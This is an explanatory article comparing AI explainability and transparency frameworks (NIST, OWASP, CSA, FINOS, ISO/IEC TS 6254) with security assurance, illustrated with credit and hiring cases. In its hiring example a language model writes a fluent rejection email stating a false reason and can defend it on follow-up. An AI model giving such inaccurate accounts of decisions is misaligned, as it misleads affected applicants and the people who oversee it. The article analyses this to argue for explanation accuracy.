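# AI explainability and algorithmic transparency frameworks, and where they go beyond security assurance

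## Transparency, explainability and security assurance defined

Banks, employers and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. Explainability and transparency frameworks are the laws, standards, codes and guidance that set out what an organisation must disclose about such a system and what reasons it must give for the system's outputs. Transparency means disclosing that an organisation uses a system, along with the system's purpose, data and limits. Explainability is the ability of a system, or of the people who run it, to give understandable reasons for its outputs. Security assurance, a separate discipline, provides evidence-based confidence that a system's protections hold against stated threats.

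Suppose that a bank refuses a woman a loan. An outside company, the provider, built the scoring system that rated her application, and the bank, as deployer, followed the rating. Security testers attacked the system for weeks and could not read other customers' files, tamper with the model or manipulate it into approving a bad application. Frameworks call the woman an affected person, meaning someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of AI. She may still ask questions that even good security testing does not address: whether a machine took part in the decision, which data it used, why the result came out as it did, what she would have to change to get a different one, whether the rule was fair, and who is responsible for it.

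In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. (After an executive order that autumn, US agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) OCC (2026) lists cybersecurity and legal compliance as separate components of control, places reporting and transparency under oversight, and uses "assurance" only for evidence that controls keep working. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC had not addressed the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

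The objection is a little too strong. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the OCC warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and includes explainability among the factors for rating a use as risky. But the framework creates no enforceable requirement and leaves a bank's existing legal duties to applicants unchanged. In a footnote, the OCC also says the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, those that produce content or take actions. It leaves other models, which would include a conventional credit score, to separate guidance.

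### What happened, how and why

The most convenient starting point for definitions is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. It is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size and sector. The 2023 text is still the published version, but it now carries a notice that a revision is under way.

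NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on trustworthiness, distinguishes three concepts by the questions they can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability can answer "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the refused applicant, "what happened" might be that the bank ran her file through a particular version of the model on Tuesday, with data from a credit bureau, and that an employee then confirmed the refusal. "How" would cover which inputs the model took and how it calculated a score from them. "Why" might be that the model treated two late payments last year as a sign that she might not repay.

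NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as the meaning of the output in the context of what the system is for. The distinction between "how" (explainability) and "why" (interpretability) is small in practice. NIST suggests addressing poor interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which most people would call an explanation.

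Other sources define these terms differently. The law firm Debevoise observes that the three terms have no widely accepted official definitions and that many of the official ones conflict. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) limits transparency to telling people that they are dealing with AI or with something AI made. It defines interpretability as how useful an output is to its intended reader, and explainability as how easily someone can understand the process behind it. NIST's own definitions also differ. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a NIST report, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, and its "process" includes documentation and information about development data. A fact sheet about training data therefore counts as an explanation in the 2021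 report but as transparency in the 2023 framework.

These definitions matter when a rule imposes a duty to explain. Suppose a lender's letter gives a low credit score and high debts as the reasons for a refusal. Under NIST's scheme, the letter serves interpretability because it tells the applicant why. Debevoise classifies the same letter as "rationale explainability", which identifies the factors that weighed most in the decision. It distinguishes this from explaining the steps that people and machine took (process), the model's purpose and features (design), the data, or the model's inner workings. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, which on this reading means the rationale and not the inner workings. A bank's promise of "explainability" would therefore mean very little unless the bank specified which kind. In its broadest sense, interpretability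 is the degree to which a person can understand either a model's workings or the meaning of its output, so it helps to check which definition a writer is using.

### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as the refusal of one applicant for credit. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example that missed payments affect its scores more than any other factor. A regulator who wants to know whether a model relies on postcodes needs a global explanation. That kind of explanation can mislead the applicant, who needs a local one, because missed payments may matter most across all customers even though she has never missed one.

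Some models are simple enough to provide both at once. For example, a lender might give 40 points for two years without a missed payment, 30 for debts below a third of income and 20 for three years in the same job, and lend to anyone with at least 60 points. These rules are the entire model, so anyone can read them and see how the lender treats every applicant. An applicant with 50 points can see that she lacks the 40 for two years without a missed payment. Researchers call such models self-interpretable. Short decision trees are also self-interpretable, because a reader can follow one branch from the input to the result.

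Most modern models are not transparent in this sense. Debevoise contrasts rule-based algorithms, in which a reviewer with enough time can trace how each input led to the output, with large language models, which have too many parameters to trace step by step and give answers that vary from run to run. The contrast is sound, but the variation is secondary. A neural network that computes a credit score can return the same number every time and still be unreadable, because no single parameter in it represents anything a person would recognise. Traceability also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a reviewer can inspect a decision tree with fifty thousand branches and learn little from it.

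For opaque models, analysts compute explanations afterwards, called post-hoc explanations. Typically, a program feeds the model many altered versions of an input, records how the output changes, and summarizes the results. The summary may be a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, or a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. It may also be a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the input would have changed the output. A counterfactual explanation can be true of the model and still mislead an applicant about what to do.

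The best-known attribution method, SHAP, starts from the model's average output and divides up the difference between that average and the output in the case at hand:

output = average output + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

If the model puts the average applicant's risk of default at 10% and this applicant's at 25%, SHAP divides the difference of 15 percentage points among her inputs. It might assign +12 to her late payments, +5 to her debts and −2 to her long employment. To find each number, the method supplies the inputs to the model one at a time, records how far each one shifts the output, and averages the shifts over every possible order. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so software approximates. The numbers come from a second calculation about the model, though they look like a readout of its reasoning because they always add up to the full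 difference. That calculation has its own assumptions, notably about what to substitute for an input that the method has not yet supplied.

A post-hoc explanation can therefore misdescribe how a model reached its decision even when the decision about the applicant was correct. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy, which is how correctly an explanation reflects the way the system produced its output, from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was correct. They note that researchers had standard measures for decision accuracy in 2021 but were still developing them for explanation accuracy. Debevoise holds that a language model asked to explain its own answer will almost certainly do so inaccurately. That may be too sweeping, but a lender would be unwise to put such an explanation in a refusal letter without checking it against the model's behaviour.

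The same law firm defends opaque models by arguing that a loan officer does not know exactly how she weighed each factor either, and that the law has never required her to. This is a fair point about what the law requires, but a weaker argument against requiring more of machines, since a bank can rerun its model on a thousand variants of one application and cannot do that with the officer.

An explanation also differs from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is right or lawful. "The model lowered your score because of your postcode" may be a completely accurate explanation and still prompt a dispute about fairness.

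### How security assurance works

*Assurance and Trustworthiness*, which reproduces NIST guidance, uses "security functionality" to mean the features and mechanisms that protect a system, and "security assurance" to mean the measure of confidence that they work as intended. For example, a lock is functionality, while the reasons for believing it will hold are assurance. Engineers build up these reasons in steps, from an asset to a claim.

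*Appendix C Glossary of Terms* repeats NIST's definition of an asset as anything that has value to an organisation. For the lender, an asset might be the database of income figures that feeds the scoring model.

A threat is a way for that asset to come to harm. Common concerns that NIST names for AI systems include adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err), poisoned training data, and theft of models or data through the system's own interfaces. A useful description of a threat includes an attacker. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2026) classifies attacks on AI by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The lender's attacker could be a loan broker with an ordinary login who wants his clients to look richer than they are.

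To guard against a broker who alters income figures, the bank sets a control, which is a measure that reduces a stated risk and can be checked. For example, the database might accept changes to income figures from only two named employees and log every change. Testers then log in as brokers and spend a week trying to alter figures. The evidence consists of their notes, the logs and a record of the system's state that week.

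The evidence supports a claim. NIST, following an international standard, defines a claim as a true-false statement that a precisely defined property stays within certain limits, under stated conditions and for a stated time. "No broker account can alter a stored income figure in the current version" comes close to meeting this definition, but "The system is secure" does not, because nobody could say what would make it false. In practice, engineers tend to write the claim early and then look for evidence that would support or refute it.

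Security assurance is strong because it is this narrow, which is also why it offers the refused applicant so little. An asset is something of value to an organisation, so her interest in a refusal she can understand counts as one only if the bank chooses to list it. NIST's guidance on secure engineering refers more broadly to protecting "stakeholders' assets from loss", and an applicant is arguably a stakeholder, but someone still has to include her as one.

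### Questions that remain when nobody attacks

A question about an AI decision goes beyond security assurance if it would still need an answer when nobody attacked or misused the system. Whether a broker could alter an income figure is a security question, because it matters only if a broker might be dishonest. A refused applicant would need to know whether a machine took part in the decision, and what they would have to change to be accepted, even if every broker were honest. NIST accepts that security is distinct from fairness and transparency. It calls "highly secure but unfair systems" undesirable and observes that a transparent system is not necessarily secure or fair. It adds that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has these qualities.

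Her question about data is only partly about security. If someone broke in and changed her file, she has a security problem. But if the credit bureau confused her with someone of the same name, the bank will have the wrong figure even if every protection worked perfectly.

The test is open to challenge, because security practitioners also deal with harms that involve no attacker. The definitions collected in NIST's *Security Assurance* include one that covers any "[security or privacy] claim" and another that requires sufficient protection against unintentional errors by users or software. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on how organisations handle AI incidents, covers harms from malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. The software security standards published by OWASP, a nonprofit foundation, include some questions about explanation. On these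 broader readings, the namesake error could count as a security failure. "Misuse" can also be read broadly. A bank that uses a model built for marketing to decide on loans is misusing it in the everyday sense, but no access control will block this, because the bank itself authorised the use.

Accountability seems the hardest case for the test, because the same list of definitions includes it as a security goal, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. There it has a technical meaning, the ability to trace an action to the person or account that performed it. A log may show that employee 212 confirmed the refusal at 14:06, but the applicant wants to know who must defend the rule that employee 212 applied. *Map*, part of a companion guide to NIST's framework, is closer to the applicant's question. It asks organisations to write down who is responsible for the AI's decisions and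 what information people affected by the AI can get.

A bank could also use the method. Testers could check the claim that "every refused applicant receives the reasons that most lowered her score" as strictly as any claim about brokers. The test therefore identifies a set of questions, but not which department should answer them or with what tools. Its boundary is unclear for accidents and privacy, but much clearer for fairness. The definition in NIST's *System Assurance*, one of the broadest, requires justified confidence that a system "functions as intended" and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. A scoring model can meet that definition even if it marks down everyone from one district, as long as the bank intended it to.

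## OWASP's security standards and what they ask about explanation

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is OWASP's free catalogue of security requirements for AI systems. Version 1.0, released in 2026, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Developers can use it as a checklist, auditors can test a finished system against it, and a bank buying a scoring model can cite individual requirements when evaluating the vendor. OWASP modelled it on its older standard for web applications and kept the principle that people must be able to implement, test and verify every requirement. Drafts of the AISVS also contained requirements about explaining decisions, but version 1.0 lacks the chapter that held most of them.

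Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is the baseline for every AI system. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other settings where systems must withstand sophisticated attacks. A bank's credit-scoring system would need at least level 2 and arguably level 3. The importance of a decision therefore affects which requirements apply, but mainly by calling for stronger security.

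### One requirement, from threat to evidence

OWASP gives requirement C9.4.3 as an example: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An agent is AI software that plans and takes actions with some independence. Its credentials are the keys or certificates that prove its identity to other systems. Suppose the lender uses an agent to fetch applicants' files from the credit bureau. A thief who copies the agent's key can fetch files too, until the key stops working. Rotating credentials means replacing them regularly, which limits how long a stolen key works.

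An auditor would start by asking for the schedule. If the bank replaces keys every 30 days, she lists all its agents and checks whether any has a key older than that. The logs of past replacements show whether the bank does this routinely or did it only once, just before the audit. Finally, she tries an old key on the credit bureau's system. If it still works, the bank has been issuing new keys without cancelling the old ones, and the thief can still use the stolen key. OWASP supports such checks with a research wiki that lists the attacks each requirement defends against, the audit steps, the evidence to collect, and known gaps in the available tools.

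Some companies would fail at the first step. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says organisations at the lowest level of maturity give their agents shared, long-lived keys and have no way to revoke them. At the next level, each agent has its own role and a dedicated service rotates its credentials.

C9.4.3 sets no maximum interval for replacing keys, though, so a bank that replaced its keys every ten years would still have a defined schedule. Even a requirement this concrete leaves the auditor something to judge, which partly answers the objection that requirements about explanation are too vague to test.

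### What the scope rules exclude

OWASP derives four principles from the standard's name, according to the preface in a partly translated Japanese copy of the pre-release text. "Artificial Intelligence" means that a control must work on the data, the model, the agents or another AI component, not on ordinary software. "Security" means that it must directly reduce an identified security, privacy or safety risk. "Verification" means that testing, inspection or audit can objectively determine whether a system conforms, so OWASP leaves out subjective or aspirational guidance. "Standard" concerns only consistent structure and terminology.

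An explanation requirement could satisfy the principle of verification, since an auditor can sample fifty refusal letters and compare the reasons in them with the model's behaviour. The principle of security is harder to satisfy. A vague letter leaks no data and helps no attacker, so someone would have to argue that an unexplained refusal is itself a safety or privacy risk. "Verify that applicants find the letter helpful" would violate both principles, at least until someone defined helpfulness as a score on a test.

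OWASP also states that the AISVS is not a governance framework and does not cover how to assess risk. For governance, it refers readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, compliance guides for the EU AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A bank would use those sources to work out which risks matter, then look in the AISVS for technical controls. The duty to give an applicant the reasons for a decision would therefore have to come from outside the AISVS.

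### The chapters missing from version 1.0

OWASP first planned something broader. In an early draft, OWASP described the AISVS as a checklist for the "security and ethical considerations" of AI applications and listed 13 chapters. Its description of the released version mentions only security. Most chapters kept their subject and changed their titles slightly or not at all. These are the larger changes:

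| Early draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Training Data Governance & Bias Management | Training Data Integrity & Traceability |
| Privacy Protection & Personal Data Management | No chapter |
| Human Oversight and Trust | No chapter |
| No chapter | Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security |

(The Model Context Protocol is a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data.)

OWASP has given no reason for these changes, and its scope rules don't explain them well. In March 2026, when the draft still had 14 chapters, OWASP was already stating that the AISVS was not a governance framework. OWASP also removed the privacy chapter, even though the preface counts privacy risks as within scope. OWASP may have moved some of its requirements into other chapters, or the editors may have wanted a shorter standard.

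OWASP's *付録 D* (Appendix D), an inventory of controls in the March draft, is the best record of what the oversight chapter required. By then, the new chapter on the Model Context Protocol had apparently moved oversight and trust from Chapter 13 to Chapter 14. Chapter 14 required human-readable explanations of decisions, and studies in which people evaluated the quality of those explanations. It also covered counterfactual explanations and feature attributions from SHAP or LIME. LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the opaque model's behaviour around one case.

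Under the same chapter, developers would write a model card, a standard document that gives a model's intended uses, performance and known failures, and update it as the model changed. They would also measure how uncertain the model was, check those measurements against real outcomes, and send cases above a certain level of uncertainty to a person. The inventory has no entry for explanation accuracy. The studies with human readers would have had to test more than clarity to fill that gap.

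The March inventory has twelve entries for human oversight, and eleven of them refer to requirements outside chapter 14, in chapters whose subjects remain in version 1.0. These requirements include approval before an agent deletes data or moves money, and a safeguard against an agent that gets approval for one action and then carries out another. They are meant to stop a harmful action in time. A loan officer who must confirm each refusal could satisfy a rule of this kind without learning why the model recommended refusing.

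Bias seems to have become less prominent in the draft before the final version. The early draft put bias management in its first chapter, but the March inventory lists no bias test for that chapter. The inventory's only entry on bias, in chapter 14, calls for documentation of "ethical considerations and bias assessment". The draft glossary (*付録 A*, Appendix A) defines bias as systematic error that can lead to unfair or discriminatory outcomes, and separately defines "bias exploitation" as an attacker's use of a model's known biases to manipulate its output. The second definition fits easily in a security standard, but the first describes a harm that a bank can cause without any attacker.

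Chapter 7 of OWASP's 14-chapter draft, *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, has a short section on explainability and transparency with three requirements. Its stated aim is for users to understand the reasons for decisions. At level 1, developers must remove system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and back-end data from any explanation. At level 2, the interface must show users a confidence score or a summary of the reasoning for important decisions. At level 3, the system must log technical evidence such as feature attributions. Version 1.0 keeps chapter 7 under the same title, so if an explanation requirement survived, it would most likely be there.

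At the lowest level, a developer need not explain anything, and the only requirement about explanations is to remove material from them. Because of the "or" at level 2, a screen that reads "refuse, 92% confidence" would comply without giving a reason. The user of a credit-scoring system is normally the loan officer, so even a good summary of the reasoning might never reach the applicant.

OWASP's drafts are stricter about the accuracy of one narrower kind of explanation. Some language models answer questions by first retrieving documents, and chapter 7 of the draft requires such systems to name the documents behind an answer. The software must take these references from its record of what it retrieved, and must not let the model write them. This is a level 1 requirement, and an auditor can test it by comparing the references with the retrieval record. No equally simple record exists for the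 weight that a neural network gave to a late payment, which may be part of why the rules on decisions are looser.

OWASP's *付録 C*, a draft appendix on AI coding tools, also uses the word "explainability", this time for explanations aimed at auditors and developers. It requires a log that links each prompt and response to the resulting code change. At the highest level, it also requires reports on why the tool made its suggestions, for use in security reviews. These explanations help someone find out how a flaw got into a program.

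### The AI Exchange on explanation, discretion and bias

OWASP's other large project in this area is the AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security and privacy. More than 70 experts write it and revise it continuously, according to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. It is more influential than most such guides because those experts also supplied much of the text for an international and a European standard on AI security.

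*General controls*, the OWASP AI Exchange's chapter on general measures, devotes one paragraph to explainability, while the neighbouring entry on human and automated oversight runs to several pages. According to that paragraph, explanations can help users trust a model and can sometimes stop them from trusting it too much, for example when the reasoning turns out to be simplistic or wrong. Explanations of how a model works can also help security assessors judge its risks. The paragraph does not cover how to produce or check an explanation.

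Two of those benefits conflict, and which one a user gets depends on the explanation. A loan officer who sees that a refusal rests mainly on one late payment from four years ago may overrule it. If she sees only a fluent paragraph about "overall financial profile", she may confirm the refusal with more confidence than before. OWASP lists the control among measures that limit the effects of unwanted model behaviour, so it presumably has the first case in mind.

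OWASP gives transparency its own entry and distinguishes it from explaining individual decisions. Transparency means telling users roughly how a model works, how its developers trained it and on what kind of data, how accurate it is likely to be, and which risks remain, so that they can decide how far to rely on the system and what data to give it. The simplest form is telling people that they are dealing with AI. This is close to what NIST's framework means by transparency, but the stated purpose is narrower, since it concerns the choices of people who use the system and not, for example, an applicant whose bank uses it.

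A third control, labelled "discrete" (evidently a misspelling of "discreet"), is to minimise access to technical details that could help attackers. Examples include considering this risk before publishing technical articles, keeping technical details out of the model's output, and remembering that attackers are less familiar with some kinds of model than with others. The last example is questionable advice for a lender. Attackers can read any scorecard that applicants can read, but a model unfamiliar to attackers will probably be unfamiliar to auditors too.

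OWASP recognises the conflict and tells readers to weigh discretion against transparency. Its solution is to minimise information that can help attackers "while being transparent", which restates the problem. Suppose a lender publishes that two years without a missed payment are worth 40 points. Honest applicants learn what to work towards, but a dishonest broker also learns which record is most useful to forge. The broker gains little if the lender checks payment records with the credit bureau. The lender would be more exposed if its model relied on something applicants could invent and nobody could verify. The advice would be more useful if it separated those cases. Experiments are needed to establish how much an explanation reveals to attackers.

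The AI Exchange recommends test runs that measure unwanted bias, because an attack on a model can show up as a change in its bias. It leaves out the details of bias detection because bias, unless an attack causes it, "is not a security concern". Suppose the lender's model refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 15% of similar applicants elsewhere. If the gap appeared last week, someone may have tampered with the training data, and the security team should investigate. If the gap has existed since launch because the model learned it from old lending decisions, it falls outside the security team's remit, even though it harms applicants just as much.

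Other security specialists do classify bias as a security risk. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risks, lists it alongside data poisoning in *P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data*. But the assessment questions for P.2.6 cover how a company evaluates and maintains its models and tracks where its data came from, so a company could answer all of them without finding out whom the bias disadvantages.

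The AI Exchange covers transparency and fairness in its guidance on governing AI. It distinguishes risks *to* AI, such as attacks, from risks *by* AI, such as threats to fairness. It suggests asking of every new project whether the organisation can provide the required transparency and sufficiently reduce bias against protected groups. A table that matches legal duties to departments assigns transparency and automated decisions to the compliance and privacy teams. The guide therefore leaves these matters to people outside the security team. That is reasonable if those people exist, but a small lender with a security contractor and no compliance team could easily follow all the security advice and still overlook transparency and bias.

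### Security frameworks that do include explanation

OWASP might be a special case because its projects are mainly for people who build and test software. Other security bodies include explanation or transparency among their controls and threats, for several purposes.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, publishes an AI Controls Matrix of security and governance controls in 18 domains. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), written for companies that build AI applications for end users, begins with audit and assurance. It tells these companies to identify the laws and standards that apply to them and to audit their compliance, with a focus on data protection, model transparency, fairness and security controls. It also lists model bias as a risk alongside data breaches and adversarial attacks. This view of assurance is wider than the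 OWASP AI Exchange's view of security. But such an audit can find a missing explanation only where a law or standard already requires one, and the evidence it collects (policies, logs, training records, system configurations) would not show whether an applicant understood her refusal letter.

The Alliance's website also carries a more ambitious proposal, which is not part of the matrix. *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025) rates explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they are faithful to what the model did, comprehensible, consistent, easy to obtain and useful to engineers. Novack works for Aiceberg, which helps businesses build explainability into their systems, and gives no experiments to support the scores. Faithfulness, which NIST calls explanation accuracy, is rightly a separate criterion, but averaging the scores can hide a low one. Large language models get 2 for faithfulness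 and 1 for consistency, but they average 3 because they get 5 for being comprehensible and 5 for being easy to obtain. Transformers, the neural networks these models are built on, average only 2.6, so the language models rate as more explainable than transformers because their accounts of themselves are so readable. Novack does warn that these accounts may be untrue and that the right balance of criteria depends on the use. For a refusal letter, a minimum score for faithfulness would be safer than an average.

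Explanation also helps to find faults. *Lack of Explainability*, an entry in a catalogue of controls from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, treats opacity as a threat in itself because it makes it hard to diagnose failures, detect hidden bias and meet legal requirements for transparency. None of these problems requires an attacker, so FINOS uses "threat" more broadly than a vulnerability tester would. A related control requires generative systems to cite or link to the documents behind their responses. This suits a chatbot that answers questions about bank policy, but does little for a credit score, where the source is the applicant's own file and she wants to know how the model weighed it.

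ETSI, a European standards body, based its baseline security requirements for AI on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The code recommends that developers make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, such as by making those outputs explainable or interpretable. In the lender's case, that person is the loan officer, who cannot sensibly answer for a refusal if all she has is a number. An explanation that helps her catch a mistake also helps the applicant, but only if she has the time and authority to act on it.

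## Three explainability frameworks from NIST, ISO/IEC and the UK regulator

Security bodies that ask for explanations offer little help in judging whether an explanation is good. Three other frameworks focus on that question. NIST's four principles describe the properties an explanation should have. The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 helps organisations choose explanation methods for different audiences, and guidance from the UK's data protection regulator lists what to tell people about a decision. All three are voluntary, although the UK guidance is partly meant to help organisations comply with binding laws.

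Suppose a logistics company uses software to screen applicants for a job as warehouse supervisor. The software reads each CV, combines what it finds with online test results to produce a score out of 100, and rejects anyone below 60. One applicant scores 52. The company emails him to say it rejected him because he has only 18 months' experience of managing staff. That figure is correct, but the scoring model gives almost no weight to management experience. It marked him down for a year out of work that never happened, because the software misread the dates on his CV. A language model wrote the email from the CV and the job advert, with no access to the calculation behind the score.

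### NIST's four principles

In their 2021 report for NIST, Phillips and colleagues set out four principles for AI systems that need to be explainable, and accept that some systems don't need to be. Their *explanation* principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard of quality, so even a false or unintelligible explanation satisfies it.

*Meaningful* requires the intended recipient to understand the explanation. The email also meets this requirement, because any applicant can understand a sentence about managing staff. It wouldn't help a developer find the fault, but the company wrote it for applicants. Phillips and colleagues say that what people find meaningful depends on their roles, knowledge and purposes, and changes as they gain experience with a system.

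The email fails on *explanation accuracy* because it misstates how the software produced the score. If the applicant believes the email, he may spend another year managing staff and reapply, and the software will misread the same dates. A company that met only the first two principles could send every applicant a clear but false reason.

An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the decision is correct. Suppose a second applicant lacks the forklift licence that the job requires. The software correctly rejects her for that, but the language model's email again gives the wrong reason, management experience. The first applicant's rejection was wrong, but if the company had written "our software found that you were out of work in 2022", the explanation would have been accurate and he could have replied with his payslips. Accurate explanations are probably most valuable when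 the decision is wrong, because they help people find the mistake.

Making an explanation more accurate can also make it less meaningful to its audience. A list of 300 weights may describe the scoring model completely but mean nothing to the applicant, while "your employment history lowered your score" is clear and true but too vague to act on. Phillips and colleagues let the level of detail vary with the audience and the situation. They give the example of a US tornado warning, which tells people to take action without explaining why forecasters issued it, because a short message reaches more people faster.

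This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves open how much an explanation can omit before it becomes inaccurate. A company could truthfully name the second most important reason and leave out the most important one. The report quotes the researcher Adrian Weller, who likens a faithful explanation to "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth", but a short email can't provide the whole truth.

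*Knowledge limits* means that a system should answer only under the conditions for which its developers designed it and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. Otherwise it should decline. Phillips and colleagues illustrate both limits with software that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, which is outside the system's domain, the system should reply that it found no bird. If the user submits a picture of a bird so blurred that no species reaches the system's confidence threshold, it should reply that it found a bird but that the image is too poor to identify it.

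For the hiring software, the equivalent of the apple might be an application for an accounting job, and the equivalent of the blurred bird might be a CV whose dates the software could not read reliably. If the software had flagged those dates, a recruiter could have checked them, and the applicant might never have needed an explanation. A confidence threshold won't catch every problem, because a model that has only seen birds may classify an apple as a robin with high confidence. Developers therefore also need a separate check for inputs from outside the domain.

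According to the report, no known system in 2021 could hold a two-way conversation about its output, asking the user questions as well as answering them. That is now out of date, because anyone can have such a conversation with a chatbot. This makes explanation accuracy more important, since a language model that wrote a false email can produce equally fluent justifications for it in response to repeated follow-up questions.

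Phillips and colleagues also apply their principles to people and find that people meet them poorly. In studies of "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People are inaccurate about which facial features they use to identify someone, and most types of explanation that forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or confusing. People do somewhat better on knowledge limits, since their confidence in a decision predicts whether it is correct better than chance. A recruiter who rejected the applicant herself might therefore give him a reason no more accurate than the one in the email.

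None of the four principles has a pass mark. *Explanation* deliberately includes no measure of quality. Researchers had several ways to measure whether people understand an explanation. Their early tests of its accuracy included deleting the inputs it lists as important and checking whether the output changes. Phillips and colleagues left out evaluation of knowledge limits because they knew of so little work on it. They also exclude how organisations use a system once it is running, so a company could satisfy every principle and still ignore the applicant's reply.

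### Matching explanations to audiences in ISO/IEC TS 6254

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop computing standards together. Their technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, came out in September 2025. In it, ISO/IEC (2025) distinguishes ten groups of stakeholders, including developers, data providers, users, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects". The recruiter who works with the scores is an AI user, and the applicant is presumably an AI subject. (ISO/IEC isn't entirely consistent about this, because it also calls someone who applies for a loan an "end user".)

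Each group has its own objectives. Developers want to find and fix faults, and a company that sells an AI service may need to show that it complies with the law. AI users often want reassurance that a decision is appropriate, or want to justify their own actions to someone else. ISO/IEC gives the examples of a doctor who considers overruling an automated diagnosis because it is unusual and a judge who wants to know how far to rely on a risk score in a bail case.

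The methods fall into four main families, and the choice depends on the audience's expertise, on whether they want to understand one decision or the whole system, and on how much depth they need. For the hiring software, the matching might go like this:

- *Empirical analysis* examines how a system behaves on selected data. The developer could collect CVs that the software wrongly rejected, notice that most of them use two columns, and trace the fault to the program that reads dates.
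- *Post hoc methods*, such as SHAP, would suit the applicant, who needs an account of one score.
- *Inherently interpretable components*, such as a short decision tree, would suit an auditor who wants to check every rule.
- *Architecture- and task-driven methods* build explanation into the design, for example by dividing a task into steps. If the software displayed the dates it had extracted before it scored them, the recruiter could have caught the error without knowing anything about AI.

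ISO/IEC applies this guidance to the whole life of a system, from inception through design, testing and deployment to monitoring, re-evaluation and retirement. In design, testing and deployment, it separates work on the component that produces explanations from the use of explanations to improve the system. A tester, for example, would check the quality of the explanations and also use them to look for faults in the scoring model. Monitoring and re-evaluation matter because an accurate explanation template may become false when the company retrains the model on new data. Retirement matters because an applicant may challenge a rejection after the company has switched the software off.

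TS 6254 differs most from NIST's principles in its definitions. It defines an explanation as expressing either a *rationale* or a *justification* in a way that people can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, "without assumption" about which causes affected it. A justification in this technical sense could still be unfair or unlawful.

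If 18 months of management experience would have been enough to reject someone, the company's email gives a justification in ISO/IEC's sense and therefore counts as an explanation. However, it fails NIST's accuracy principle. A company that promises "explanations in line with TS 6254" has therefore not promised to tell applicants what actually lowered their scores, unless it specifies that it means rationales.

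ISO/IEC also accepts that an explanation for someone affected by a decision may put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is reasonable within limits. If five inputs lowered an applicant's score, it makes sense to tell him about the two he can change, but the explanation should not cite an input that had no real influence, however easy it is to understand.

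One of the defined terms, *behavioural accuracy*, measures how well the outcomes that an explanation would lead someone to expect match the decisions the system makes. For example, the rule "the software rejects anyone who has spent more than six months out of work" might predict 95 of every 100 decisions correctly. Its behavioural accuracy would be high even if the model relied on something else that tends to accompany such gaps, such as the applicant's age. Phillips and colleagues cite research that makes the same point, that an explanation can imitate a model's predictions and still mislead people about how it works.

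ISO/IEC defines transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system to the people concerned, and excludes it from the specification's concept of explainability. It also leaves fairness frameworks out of scope, although it recognises that they can help people understand a system. An annex covers the limitations of explanations, and in a March 2025 draft it had headings on confirmation bias, excessive persuasion, information overload, and security and privacy. Excessive persuasion seems the most relevant to the email, whose one accurate fact makes its false reason more convincing.

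### Certification to a technical specification

TS 6254 is of little use to a company that wants a certificate. Under the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC's drafting rules, a technical specification covers a subject that may later have an International Standard but does not have one yet, for example because experts have not reached consensus or the technology is still developing. A technical specification may contain requirements, so the label alone doesn't rule out certification. The bigger obstacle is that ISO/IEC presents TS 6254 as a description of approaches, with a non-exhaustive list of methods that organisations can use. A certifier needs requirements that a company could fail to meet, and a list of options provides very few.

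BSI, the UK's national standards body, also calls it guidance. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025) describes the specification as a supplement to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard to which KPMG Australia and other organisations are certified. But a management-system certificate is evidence of how a company runs its AI work in general, and the logistics company could hold one and still send the email. A supplier that claims "ISO certification for explainability" should have to say which document it means.

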